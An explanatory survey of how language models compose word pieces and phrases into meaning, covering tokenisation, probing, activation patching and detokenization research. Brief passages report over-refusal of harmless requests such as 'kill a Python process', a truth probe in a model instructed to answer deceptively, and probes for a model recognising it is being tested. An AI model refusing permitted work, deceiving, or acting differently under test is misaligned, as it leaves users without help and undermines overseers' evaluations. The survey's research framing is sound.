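# Compositional meaning in language models below the sentence: words, phrases and what safety evaluators can read from them

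## Word pieces, words and the question of composed meaning

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary and not always whole words. The model then computes with vectors, long lists of numbers that represent those tokens. An expression is compositional when its meaning follows from the meanings of its parts and the way they combine. For example, anyone who knows "brown" and "cow" can work out "brown cow". Researchers want to know whether the model's vectors come to represent composed meaning for whole words and short phrases. The question also matters to people who check models for safety, because some of their methods depend on reading those vectors.

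### From text to vectors

The tokeniser's vocabulary comes from statistics and has little to do with grammar. The most widely used method, byte-pair encoding, keeps frequent words whole and breaks rarer ones into pieces. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "unhappiness", which might be split into "un", "h" and "appiness". That split keeps the prefix but breaks up "happy". Other splits look arbitrary. *Words, Subwords, and Morphemes* (2023) shows that the tokeniser of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, splits "tulips" into "tul" and "ips" but leaves "bulbs" whole.

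Many sequences of pieces can spell the same word, but the tokeniser normally produces only one of them. *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (2024) gives the example of a tokeniser that splits "probability" into "prob" and "ability" and so never produces the letter-by-letter version. Researchers can still feed a model an unusual split, as Busigin and Pinter (2026) did in *Inside the LLM Word Factory* with words such as "table", which can be given to the model as one token or as "ta" and "ble". If the model produces much the same vector either way, it has recovered the word from its fragments, which is called detokenization.

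Their main test model was Llama 2-7B, an open model from Meta with about seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). For each token, the model looks up a vector of 4,096 numbers, called the token's embedding. The embedding for "appiness" is the same in every text, so it contains no information about the "un" before it. Any meaning the model gets from combining the word pieces must come from its 32 layers.

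Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: at each token it assigns weights to that token and the earlier ones, and mixes information from them accordingly. The MLP (for "multilayer perceptron", also called the feed-forward network) transforms the vector at one position and has no access to the others. Both parts add their output to what is already there. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer turns the vector h at one position into a new vector in two steps:

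h′ = h + attention(h and the vectors at earlier positions)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

This running sum is the residual stream. Its value at one position after a given layer is a hidden state, which researchers examine when they look for meaning inside a model.

According to Kaplan and colleagues, when a model processes "unhappiness" as "un", "h" and "appiness", attention carries information about the first two pieces to the position of the last. They say the MLPs there supply a representation of the whole word, which the model adds to the residual stream until it dominates. The pieces have to be combined at the last position because a position in a left-to-right model cannot attend to later ones. For the same reason, no hidden state can reflect a whole phrase before the phrase has ended.

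### A principle that almost anything satisfies

The principle of compositionality has a long history in philosophy and linguistics. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), an entry last revised in 2025, it holds that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents determine what the expression means. Nefdt and Potts (2024), in *Compositionality*, find precedents in the work of the logician Gottlob Frege and credit the modern form to Richard Montague, who treated English as a logician treats a formal language. Montague's version is a piece of algebra. Let F be a grammatical rule that joins expressions e₁ to eₖ, and let m assign a meaning to every expression. The language is compositional if each such rule F has a matching operation G on meanings, so that

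m(F(e₁, …, eₖ)) = G(m(e₁), …, m(eₖ)).

For "brown cow", F puts the adjective before the noun. G depends only on the set of brown things and the set of cows, and it returns the things that are in both.

The principle of compositionality cannot by itself be checked against a language or a model, because it puts no limit on what counts as a part, a meaning or an operation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the proofs. Janssen showed in 1983 that one can make almost any assignment of meanings compositional by changing the rules of syntax. In 1994, Zadrozny instead kept the strings and replaced the original assignment of meanings, m, with a new one, μ, such that μ(s.t) = μ(s)(μ(t)), where s.t is the string s followed by the string t. The new assignment is compositional by construction, and the old meanings can be recovered from it, since μ(s)(s) = m(s). In *Compositionality decomposed*,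 Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) describe a cruder way to satisfy the principle, which is to treat every expression as a single part and store its meaning whole.

Suppose a researcher has one vector for "kick", one for "the bucket" and one for "kick the bucket". A flexible enough function can map the vectors of the parts to the vector of the whole for any list of phrases, including idioms, so finding such a function shows very little. The result is more informative if the researcher fixes the parts beforehand, allows only simple composition functions (such as addition or a weighted sum), and tests the function on phrases that were not used to fit it. Liu and Neubig (2022) take this approach in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* They call the general principle of compositionality underspecified, choose the best function from a small family, and measure the distance between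 its prediction and the vector that the model produces.

### What a test can look for

Because the principle of compositionality can't be tested by itself, Hupkes and colleagues broke it into narrower properties. Research on words and short phrases mostly uses three of these, localism, substitutivity and systematicity, and a model could have one of them without the others.

Liu and Neubig chose localism, the property that the meaning of a whole depends only on its immediate parts and how they join, regardless of how those parts got their own meanings. Arithmetic is local because 14 − (2 + 3) keeps its value when 5 replaces the bracket. Natural language fits localism less well. If "biblioklepts" and "book thieves" mean the same, strict localism implies that "Carla believes that biblioklepts steal" and "Carla believes that book thieves steal" cannot differ in meaning. Yet they could differ,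 because Carla may never have met the rarer word. Context can also change what the parts mean. In "I saw a crane pick up a steel beam", an example from Nefdt and Potts, the end of the sentence shows that the crane is a machine and not a bird. A model whose vectors depart from localism may therefore be using context as a competent reader would, rather than making a mistake.

Substitutivity, in the strict sense, means that replacing a part with a synonym leaves the meaning of the whole unchanged. Research on language models often uses a looser version, in which the experimenter changes or adds a part and checks whether the meaning of the whole changes as expected. *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tests this through inference. "The runner set a new record" implies that the runner set a record, but "the police arrested an alleged thief" does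 not imply that they arrested a thief. The looser version is more useful for short phrases, but the experimenter has to specify the expected change in advance, and the test depends on that expectation being right.

Systematicity is the ability to recombine known parts. For example, someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" also understands "brown cat". A strict test needs two words that the model has seen separately but never together. This is easy to arrange for a small network trained from scratch on an artificial language, as in the work of Hupkes and colleagues. It is very hard for a model trained on a large part of the web, which is one reason Dhar and colleagues consider the older tests a poor fit for such models. It is also unclear how far systematicity extends in people. Someone who understands "within an hour" and "without a watch" may not understand "within a watch" (Stanford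 Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

### Composition against lookup

The main alternative to composition is lookup. A model that has met an expression often enough might store the whole expression and retrieve it as a unit. Any speaker must do this for some expressions. Nobody can work out from "kick" and "bucket" that "kick the bucket" means to die, and the linguist Ray Jackendoff estimated that English has around twenty-five thousand idioms. Names must be stored too, because knowing that "Alexander" and "Hamilton" are names does not tell anyone which man "Alexander Hamilton" refers to. Liu and Neubig tested four small models of the BERT and GPT-2 generation and found that, in all but one set-up, the vectors for names were harder to predict from their parts than those for other phrases.

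The line between composed phrases and stored units is not sharp. In "pull legal strings", the word "legal" modifies part of the idiom "pull strings", which otherwise looks like a stored unit. The same words may also need both treatments. The meaning of "cats and dogs" is composed from its words in "I own cats and dogs" but not in "it's raining cats and dogs", and a model has to handle each use according to its context.

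The long dispute over neural networks and meaning also began with lookup. In 1988, *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, by Fodor and Pylyshyn, contrasted knowing a language with memorising an enormous phrase book. English speakers who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John, whereas someone memorising a phrase book could learn one of these sentences without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that thoughts, like sentences, are built from reusable parts, so anyone who can form one of these two thoughts has what is needed to form the other. The neural networks of the time had no such requirement built in, so a network could represent the first thought but not the second.

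Fodor and Pylyshyn made two concessions in their paper that are often overlooked. They accepted that a network could implement a system of structured symbols. They also accepted that learning vocabulary is like memorizing a phrase book, since learning "cat" doesn't help with "deciduous conifer". Both sides therefore agree that some items are stored, and the dispute is about how expressions larger than words are handled.

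Researchers still disagree about how compositional neural networks are. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) re-examined a network that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni presented in 2023 as an answer to the challenge. They found that it struggled with rules only slightly outside its training data and was unsystematic even on many problems inside it. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) likewise holds that networks lack human-like compositionality. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) is more favourable to networks and argues that a gap between them and people remains but is smaller than ever.

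Part of the disagreement is about what would count as an answer. Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine a language with exactly four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A plain list of the four produces perfectly systematic behaviour, but it does not explain why every speaker should have all four and not three. Systematic behaviour can therefore come from storage, and explaining it requires something more. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) makes the same distinction in its title. Nefdt and Potts draw a finer distinction for people that also applies well to models. A system may give answers that only look composed, it may have complex states that an analyst can describe in compositional terms, or it may actually combine the parts. They think that large language models do the last of these in at least some cases.

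A safety evaluator who wants to know how a particular model interprets a particular phrase does not need to settle Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 challenge, which asked why human minds have no gaps of a certain kind. But their argument implies that if nothing in a network's design guarantees that it will treat similar phrases alike, success on one phrase is weak evidence about the next, which still has to be tested.

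### Why the phrase matters for safety

A programmer who asks "How can I kill a Python process?" wants to stop a running program. If "a person" replaces "a Python process", the question becomes one that a model should not help with. The alarming word, "kill", is the same in both questions, but its meaning depends on the phrase it appears in.

*Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models* (2024) uses the Python question to illustrate how a model can treat a harmless request as unsafe and refuse it. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), models refused harmless queries when the example answers included a statement of refusal, but helped when the examples gave only a rationale. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) takes the Python question from XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts. The open model Olmo-3-7B-Base did not refuse it in any of eight attempts, but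 adding certain cue tokens could cause refusals. Since refusals can change while the phrase stays the same, a refusal is poor evidence that the model misread the phrase, and a helpful answer is not much better evidence that the model composed its meaning.

That is a reason to look at hidden states directly, but the token position matters. In a left-to-right model, tokens cannot attend to later ones, so the hidden state at "kill" is identical in the two questions at every layer. The hidden states can differ only from "Python" or "person" onwards. A detector that reads them before that point, or that has learned to react to traces of "kill" at later positions, will flag both questions.

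A model could also have stored a phrase whole, such as "kill a process", which is common in writing about computers. Interpreting that phrase correctly would then be little evidence that the model can interpret a new combination such as "kill the orphaned child", where "orphaned child" is the computing term for a program that has outlived the program that started it. Evaluators constantly meet new combinations, which a model can't interpret by recalling a stored phrase.

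Most of the relevant experiments used open models with between 0.1 and 72 billion parameters, and a finding from one of them may not hold for another, let alone for the frontier systems of late 2026. There are three questions to answer. The first is whether composed meaning is present in the hidden states. A probe, which is a simple classifier or regression trained on those states, can help to show that it is. The second is whether the model uses that meaning. Dhar and colleagues state explicitly that finding information in a model does not establish this, and researchers instead use activation patching, in which they copy a hidden state from one run into another and see whether the output changes. The third is whether an evaluator can rely on reading composed meaning for phrases that nobody tested beforehand, when a wrong reading could mean a missed danger or a programmer who cannot get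 help with Python.

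## How researchers test a hidden state for composed meaning

The hidden state for "brown cow" is a list of several thousand numbers, none of them labeled "brown" or "animal". Researchers can fit a separate function to hidden states and check what it predicts, or change the states and check what happens to the model's output.

### Classifier probes

To train a probe, a researcher needs hidden states with known labels. Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, used words of two kinds: root words such as "dog", and words with meaningful parts such as "hotpot". They took each word's vector from the model, left the model itself unchanged, and fitted a logistic regression, which turns a vector h into a probability:

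P(y = 1 | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here y = 1 could mean that the word has meaningful parts. The vector w contains one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until the correct labels get high probabilities. For example, if w = (2, −1), b = −1 and h = (2, 1), then w·h + b = 2 and the probability that y = 1 is 0.88.

If a linear probe classifies new examples with high accuracy, a flat boundary in the space of hidden states separates the two classes. The information may still be present when accuracy is low, but in a form that no flat boundary can separate. For example, suppose a phrase is favourable when it contains both "not" and a negative adjective, or neither of them. No weighted sum of those two features can express this rule, but a probe that multiplies them can.

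Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, give a mathematical reason to start with linear probes and then try quadratic ones. They prove that, under standard assumptions, the final hidden states of two models with identical outputs differ only by an affine map (a linear map plus a shift). A family of probes should therefore work equally well before and after such a map. Among families with a limited number of parameters, only polynomials up to a fixed degree meet this condition, and linear probes are those of degree one. On a task about agreement between tokens, a simple quadratic probe beat a linear one by 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points of AUC in open Pythia models.

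### Has the probe only memorised words?

A probe can also score well by memorising each word's label. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear classifier can recover the input token with high accuracy from hidden states in the earliest layers. A probe could therefore learn one label for "dog" and another for "hotpot" without finding anything the two kinds of word have in common.

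Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure the risk that a probe memorises its task. They started with part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. They then made a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in all contexts. A probe can get those tags right only by memorising them. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

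A linear probe using hidden states from ELMo, a 2018 language model, scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network did about equally well on the real tags, at 97.3%, but it scored 92.8% on the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task's random tags are too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the best solution is pure memorisation. Low selectivity therefore shows only that the probe could have memorised the real labels.

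Researchers can also adapt the control to the shortcut they suspect. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning will succeed when copied into another run. States from earlier in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. The real probes had a higher AUC than the control probes, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

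Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how hard a property is to learn as well as how accurately a probe predicts it. They imagine a sender who has the vectors and their labels, and a receiver who has only the vectors. The sender transmits the first t₁ labels without any help from a probe, at a cost of log₂K bits each for K classes. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels and use it to encode the next block, retrain it on everything sent so far, and continue until all the labels have arrived. The total cost is

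L = t₁ log₂K − Σ log₂ p(labels in the next block | vectors in the next block),

where p comes from the probe as trained up to that point, and the sum runs over all the later blocks. A label to which the probe gives a probability of 0.5 costs one bit, and one to which it gives 0.9 costs 0.15 bits. If the vectors make the property easy to learn, the probe soon becomes confident and correct, and the total stays small.

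For ELMo's first layer, the probe scored 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones, but the description lengths differed much more, at 96 and 515 kilobits. At the input layer, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), yet the real tags took fewer bits to describe, 173 kilobits against 302.

A more direct safeguard is held-out vocabulary, which means testing the probe on words that were not in its training data. For phrases, the researcher has to hold out the word that could reveal the answer by itself. Suppose a probe has to separate "fake gun" from "black gun". If it has learned to detect "fake", it will also classify "fake passport" correctly, without any information about how the adjective and the noun combine. A better test uses an adjective that was not in the training data, such as "counterfeit".

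### Predicting the vector of a phrase

In a composition-function test, let r(a) and r(b) be the vectors of two parts and r(ab) the vector of the phrase. The researcher looks for a function f that brings f(r(a), r(b)) as close as possible to r(ab), on average over many phrases. Liu and Neubig compared several candidates:

- addition: r(a) + r(b)
- a weighted sum: α₁r(a) + α₂r(b), where α₁ and α₂ are numbers
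- an affine map: α₁r(a) + α₂r(b) + β, where β is a fixed vector
- a small neural network that takes both vectors as input

They scored each prediction by cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

d(u, v) = 1 − (u·v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. Length does not matter, so the sum of two vectors and their average get the same score.

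As an invented example, let r(brown) = (2, 1), r(cow) = (1, 3) and r(brown cow) = (2, 5). Addition predicts (3, 4). The dot product of (3, 4) and (2, 5) is 26, and their lengths are 5 and 5.39, so the cosine is 0.966 and the cosine distance is 0.034. A weighted sum with α₁ = 0.2 and α₂ = 1.6 predicts (2, 5) exactly, so the distance is zero.

In two dimensions, a weighted sum of any two vectors that do not lie on one line can reproduce any third vector, so that perfect fit alone is not evidence of composition. The weights have to be tested on new phrases. Let r(black) = (3, 1), r(cat) = (1, 2) and r(black cat) = (2, 3). The same weights predict (2.2, 3.4) for the phrase, at a distance of about 0.0001 from its actual vector. Now let r(red) = (3, 2), r(herring) = (1, 2) and r(red herring) = (3, −1). The weights predict (2.2, 3.6), at a distance of 0.78. In this toy language, the weights work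 for another colour and animal but fail on an idiom.

A function can predict a phrase's vector closely without combining the phrase's parts. Copying r(cow) and ignoring "brown" predicts "brown cow" at a distance of 0.002, much better than addition does. This can easily happen in a left-to-right model if the researcher reads the phrase's vector at its last word. Liu and Neubig therefore had good reason to include two functions that copy one part, and a serious composition function should beat both.

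Real hidden states tend to crowd into a narrow cone, so they have high cosines with one another whatever they mean. A high cosine between a prediction and the vector of the right phrase therefore doesn't show by itself that the prediction is good. Liu and Neubig corrected for this by dividing the average distance between the predictions and the right phrases by the average distance between the predictions and random phrases. If the average cosine were 0.98 for the right phrases and 0.96 for random ones, the distances would be 0.02 and 0.04, and the ratio would be 0.5.

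### Aligning two sets of vectors

Cosine distance can also fail to show a resemblance between two sets of vectors. Suppose the composed vectors of two words are (1, 0) and (0, 2), and the vectors for the same words as single tokens are (0, 1) and (−2, 0). Each composed vector is at right angles to the single-token vector for the same word, so both cosine distances are 1. But rotating both composed vectors 90 degrees counterclockwise produces exactly the single-token vectors.

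Orthogonal Procrustes analysis finds the rotation or reflection that best aligns two sets of vectors. Peng and colleagues applied it to 3,432 words that can enter a model either as one token or as two, such as "limit" and "li" plus "mit". They combined the vectors of the two pieces by a simple operation such as addition. If the composed vectors form the columns of a matrix X, and the whole-word vectors form the columns of Y in the same order, the best map is

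W* = argmin ‖WX − Y‖ = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of YXᵀ.

The minimum is over orthogonal matrices W, which preserve lengths and angles. The norm ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into a rotation, a stretch (Σ) and another rotation, where either rotation may include a reflection. Multiplying the two rotations without the stretch gives the best alignment.

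For vectors of 4,096 numbers, such a map has more than eight million free parameters, so its fit to the training words is a weak test. Peng and colleagues fitted the map on 2,745 words and tested it on the other 687. They applied it to each composed vector and found the whole-word vector with the highest cosine similarity to the result. Precision at 1 is the share of words for which that whole-word vector is the correct one. Crowding into a cone matters less here because the wrong words' vectors are in the same cone as the correct one.

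A high score means that the composed vectors and the whole-word vectors have nearly the same arrangement. Addition gave the best scores of the operations the researchers tried. But they added the vectors outside the model, so a good match does not show that the model's layers do anything like addition.

### Reading a vector as text

All these methods require the researcher to decide in advance what to look for. The logit lens instead turns a hidden state into a ranked list of tokens. At its last layer, a model multiplies the hidden state by a matrix W_U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same step to a hidden state h from an earlier layer. In the notation of Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*,

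p = softmax(W_U f(h)),

where f leaves h unchanged. Earlier layers do not necessarily encode information in the form that W_U expects. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens systematically gives some tokens more probability than the final layer does. The tuned lens reduces the problem by making f an affine map that researchers fit for each layer. Both lenses still produce only single tokens, and no single token spells "brown cow".

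Patchscopes, the method of Ghandeharioun and colleagues, can produce longer answers. The researcher runs the original text and saves one hidden state, then runs a second prompt that encourages repetition, such as "dog → dog; seven → seven; ?", and replaces the hidden state at the question mark with the saved one. The model continues the prompt, and the researcher reads the output as a description of the saved state. Using a prompt that asks for descriptions, Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested the last token of "Alexander the Great" at successive layers. The output referred first to Great Britain, then to the Great Depression, and finally to Alexander the Great.

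The second prompt does not include the original text, so the transplanted vector is the only source of information about it. But the layers that process the vector can add knowledge of their own, so a fluent answer may contain information that the vector did not.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, compared methods that put hidden states into words with a text-only baseline, using questions such as which currency a country uses. Llama 3.1 8B answered from the original text alone with an average accuracy of 0.64. Patchscopes scored 0.38, and a method that trains a model to answer questions about hidden states scored 0.64. On these questions, access to the hidden states gave no advantage on average, so a good score could not show that a method had read anything from the model beyond its input. The same comparison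 applies to probes, including those that detect harmful requests, because a classifier that sees only the words may do just as well.

The wording of the examples can also affect a probe's results in less obvious ways. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied probes that are supposed to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. These probes use the difference between the average hidden states for prompts that announce a test and prompts that do not. Noël kept the tasks identical and changed only the wording of the prompts without the announcement. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between probe score and model size moved from +0.94 to −0.82, so larger models seemed more aware of tests with one wording and less aware with another.

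### Information that is present but unused

Even a probe that passes every control shows only that information is present, not that the network uses it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, demonstrated this by training small neural networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some only on pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Yet a probe recovered tense from one such network with 82.8% accuracy, against 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of mixed-tense data. Guessing would have scored 50%. The probe's training and test data had no tense-bearing words in common, so memorised words do not explain the result.

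Most of the information about tense came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When the researchers used random starting vectors instead, accuracy for the same type of network fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. There is even more reason for caution with large language models. Their vectors have to serve every kind of text, so a vector may contain a property that helps with some other task but doesn't affect the answer being studied.

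### Changing the hidden state

Activation patching tests use directly. Busigin and Pinter copy either a hidden state or a single component's output from a source run into a target run, and calculate how much of the gap between the two runs the patch has closed:

share of gap closed = (patched score − target score) / (source score − target score)

If the target scores 0.4 and the source 0.9, a patch that raises the target to 0.65 closes half the gap. The two inputs should differ as little as possible. A patch from "brown cow" into "black cow" tests the contribution of the colour, while a patch from "brown cow" into "tax return" would change almost everything. Busigin and Pinter also checked whether a patch's effect was specific to detokenization by repeating the patch on ordinary sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat", where the model has no split word to assemble.

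Ablation removes something instead of replacing it. The researcher can set a component's output to zero, or remove a single direction w from a hidden state:

h′ = h − ((w·h) / (w·w)) w

If the direction w comes from a probe, removing it from the hidden state is called amnesic probing. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes this as a way to estimate the causal contribution of the information the probe found. If removing w lowers performance more than removing a random direction does, the model probably depended on that information.

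Pooling replaces several token vectors with their average. Liu and Neubig used averages as summaries of phrases, but a researcher can also put the average back into the model in place of the separate vectors. If the output hardly changes, the later layers did not depend on the vectors being separate. If it does change, the loss of word order may be the cause, since the embeddings of "guest house" and "house guest" have the same average.

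Interventions have shown that the features most closely aligned with a probe can be a poor guide to what drives a model's answer, even if they have some effect on it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model that they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few reusable directions called features. They ranked the features twice, once by how closely they aligned with the probe and once by how strongly the model's answer responded to them. Removing features that ranked high on both lists reversed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe reversed 6%, and removing random features reversed 1%. The gap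 between the first two groups narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5% when the features were chosen on half the statements and tested on the rest.

The gap between what can be recovered from a hidden state and what affects the model's predictions varies in size between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether hidden states encode the broader category that a word belongs to. Linear methods recovered the category in all four models, but in Qwen3 14B the directions they found had only a weak effect on the model's predictions.

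An ablation that has no effect is harder to interpret, because the model may use the information somewhere the ablation did not test. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer models to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could read how many brackets were open, yet removing the direction it had found from the residual stream did not lower accuracy. Blocking attention from each closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, on a scale from 0 to 1, while blocking a random attention link lowered it by 0.014. Further interventions inside the attention mechanism showed that the number of open brackets helps to direct attention to the right match.

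Probes can also miss information that a model uses. In vision models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found middle-layer states that influenced the answer even though a linear probe could barely recover the count from them.

### When an intervention misleads

Patching or ablating a hidden state may create one that the model would never produce by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that this often happens across a wide range of methods, and noted that some experiments multiply feature values by as much as 15. Later layers may respond to such states in ways they never do on ordinary text.

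In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how badly this can mislead a researcher. They planted hidden pathways in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. An intervention could switch these pathways on, but they stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. One task was to choose "he" or "she" after a text such as "The king from Paris said that". Liu and Chen then used distributed alignment search, a method that learns which direction to swap between two runs. For three of the four types of pathway, 81% to 100% of the method's successful swaps on this task worked mainly through a planted pathway. A researcher who saw only the successes would have described a mechanism that the model never uses on those prompts.

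Because the pathways were artificial, the experiment shows what can go wrong but not how often it does. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on individual units outside their normal range, and none did when a whole hidden state was copied. These low rates are only partly reassuring, because the same check caught at most 2.6% of the misleading successes when Liu and Chen planted pathways that kept every unit within its normal range and made only the combination abnormal.

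## How a model turns word pieces into a word

The earlier of the two main accounts of detokenization comes from Kaplan and colleagues, who worked mostly with Llama2-7B. They first tested whether the model's hidden states differ between real words and nonwords. To make the nonwords, they took 10,000 English words that the tokeniser splits into two, three or four pieces and shuffled the pieces. They kept pieces that usually end real words, such as "ing", in last place, so a probe could not distinguish nonwords from real words just by their endings.

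Their probe was a nearest-neighbour classifier. For each test item, it found the four training items with the most similar hidden states at the last piece and classified the item by their labels. Accuracy was near chance in the first layers, rose quickly between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89% at layer 13.

The hidden state may reflect only the fact that the pieces of a real word often occur together. To check this, Kaplan and colleagues repeated the test at the second-to-last piece of words with at least three pieces. The early pieces of a word also often occur together, but accuracy there reached only 61%. The comparison is not quite even because the model has one fewer piece to go on at that position, but the difference is large and fits the idea that something happens when the word is complete.

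### Reading the word back out

A hidden state could separate words from nonwords without identifying any particular word. To test whether hidden states identify the word, Kaplan and colleagues took words that have a token of their own and split them artificially, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". They gave the model each split word after the 100 tokens that preceded it in the original text, then compared the hidden state at the last piece with the input embedding of every token in the vocabulary. At layer 15, the closest embedding belonged to the original word more than 80% of the time, and for 93.2% of the words it did so in at least one layer. When they split words by adding a typo instead, the best layers recovered about 40% of them.

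A word without its own token has no embedding to compare with. For these words, Kaplan and colleagues used Patchscopes on the hidden state at the last piece and prompted the model to repeat the word twice. With hidden states from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the whole word in 64% of cases. The rates were much lower with hidden states from the first few layers, which also contain the last piece. This suggests that the model wasn't only guessing words from their endings, though it might have guessed some, since few words end in "appiness".

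The read-out failed at every layer for 22.6% of the multi-token words. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that these words may be missing from the model's "inner lexicon", a store of words larger than the tokeniser's vocabulary. A failed read-out is weak evidence for that. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three instruction-tuned models multiple-choice questions split into single characters. They counted how many of the original tokens appeared among the five closest matches to the hidden states. On the ARC-Easy science questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recovered at most 53.8% of the tokens in any layer but lost only 2.3 percentage points of accuracy. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct recovered 69.9% and lost 35.8 points. Qwen could probably use many words that the read-out missed.

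### Two ways to split "advanced"

Busigin and Pinter measured how close a split word comes to the intact one, which restricted them to words that have their own token. They call their measure canonicity:

canonicity = cos(h₃₀ at the last piece of the split word, h₃₀ at the intact word)

Here h₃₀ is the hidden state after Layer 30 of Llama2-7B, the second-to-last of its 32 layers, which are numbered from zero. The researchers didn't use the final layer because it reshapes the hidden state for predicting the next token.

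To test whether canonicity is related to the model's output, Busigin and Pinter sorted thousands of two-piece splits into five equal groups by canonicity. The split word and the intact word led to the same most likely next token 78% of the time in the highest group and 24% of the time in the lowest.

A low score may mean that the model processes a word's last piece as the start of a new word. After "advance" + "d", the model's predictions included "raft" and "iet", which would complete "draft" and "diet". After "ad" + "vanced", they included "technology" and "manufact", much as they did after the intact word "advanced". Likewise, "show" + "n" led to "ights", as in "nights", and "media" + "n" led to "ation", as in "nation".

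A linguist would prefer "advance" + "d" to "ad" + "vanced", and "show" + "n" to "sh" + "own", because those pieces have meaning. In both cases the model did far better with the meaningless pieces. These examples show that a model can be given meaningful pieces and still fail to combine them into the word. They do not show how common this is, because Busigin and Pinter took most of their examples from the words with the largest gap between their best and worst splits.

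A model that predicts a strange next token may still have kept the meaning, however. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models whole prompts split in unusual ways. Base models, which are trained only to continue text, produced garbled answers such as "I aam glade tio hear", but some were clearly about the question. Instruction-tuned models did much better. Across 20 benchmarks, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept 93.4% of its performance with random splits and 90.8% with text split into single letters, while OLMo-2-7B-Instruct kept 73.1% and 62.0%.

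Zheng and colleagues think that both kinds of model process the odd splits as misspellings, and that a base model then imitates them. Llama2-7B is a base model, so some of its odd predictions may be imitation too. In their main experiments, Busigin and Pinter also presented each split word alone, without a sentence that could show whether the "d" ended a word or began one.

### What attention carries and what the MLP adds

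To find out which parts of the model combine word pieces, Busigin and Pinter built pairs of split words that share one piece, where one word has high canonicity and the other low. For example, "po" + "or" scores 0.91 and "err" + "or" scores 0.48. Both words end in "or", so the embedding at the last position is the same. Any difference that arises there can only come from the first piece, through attention.

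The researchers saved the attention output at the last position in Layer 1, the model's second layer, while it processed "po" + "or". They then copied it into the run on "err" + "or" and let the model finish. Over 6,409 pairs of this kind, the average similarity to the intact successful word (here "poor") rose from 0.44 to 0.69, against 0.91 when the model processed the successful split itself. The share of the gap closed was therefore

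(0.69 − 0.44) / (0.91 − 0.44) = 53%.

No other single component closed as much of the gap in any layer. The patch also raised the share of runs in which the most likely next token matched the one for the intact successful word, from 3.5% to 27.6%. Patching in an attention output from an unrelated word raised it only to 3.9%.

The effect was largely specific to split words. On a measure that suits both cases, the same patch closed 50.8% of the gap for split words and 6.2% for the ordinary pairs that Busigin and Pinter used as a control, such as "the cat" and "a cat".

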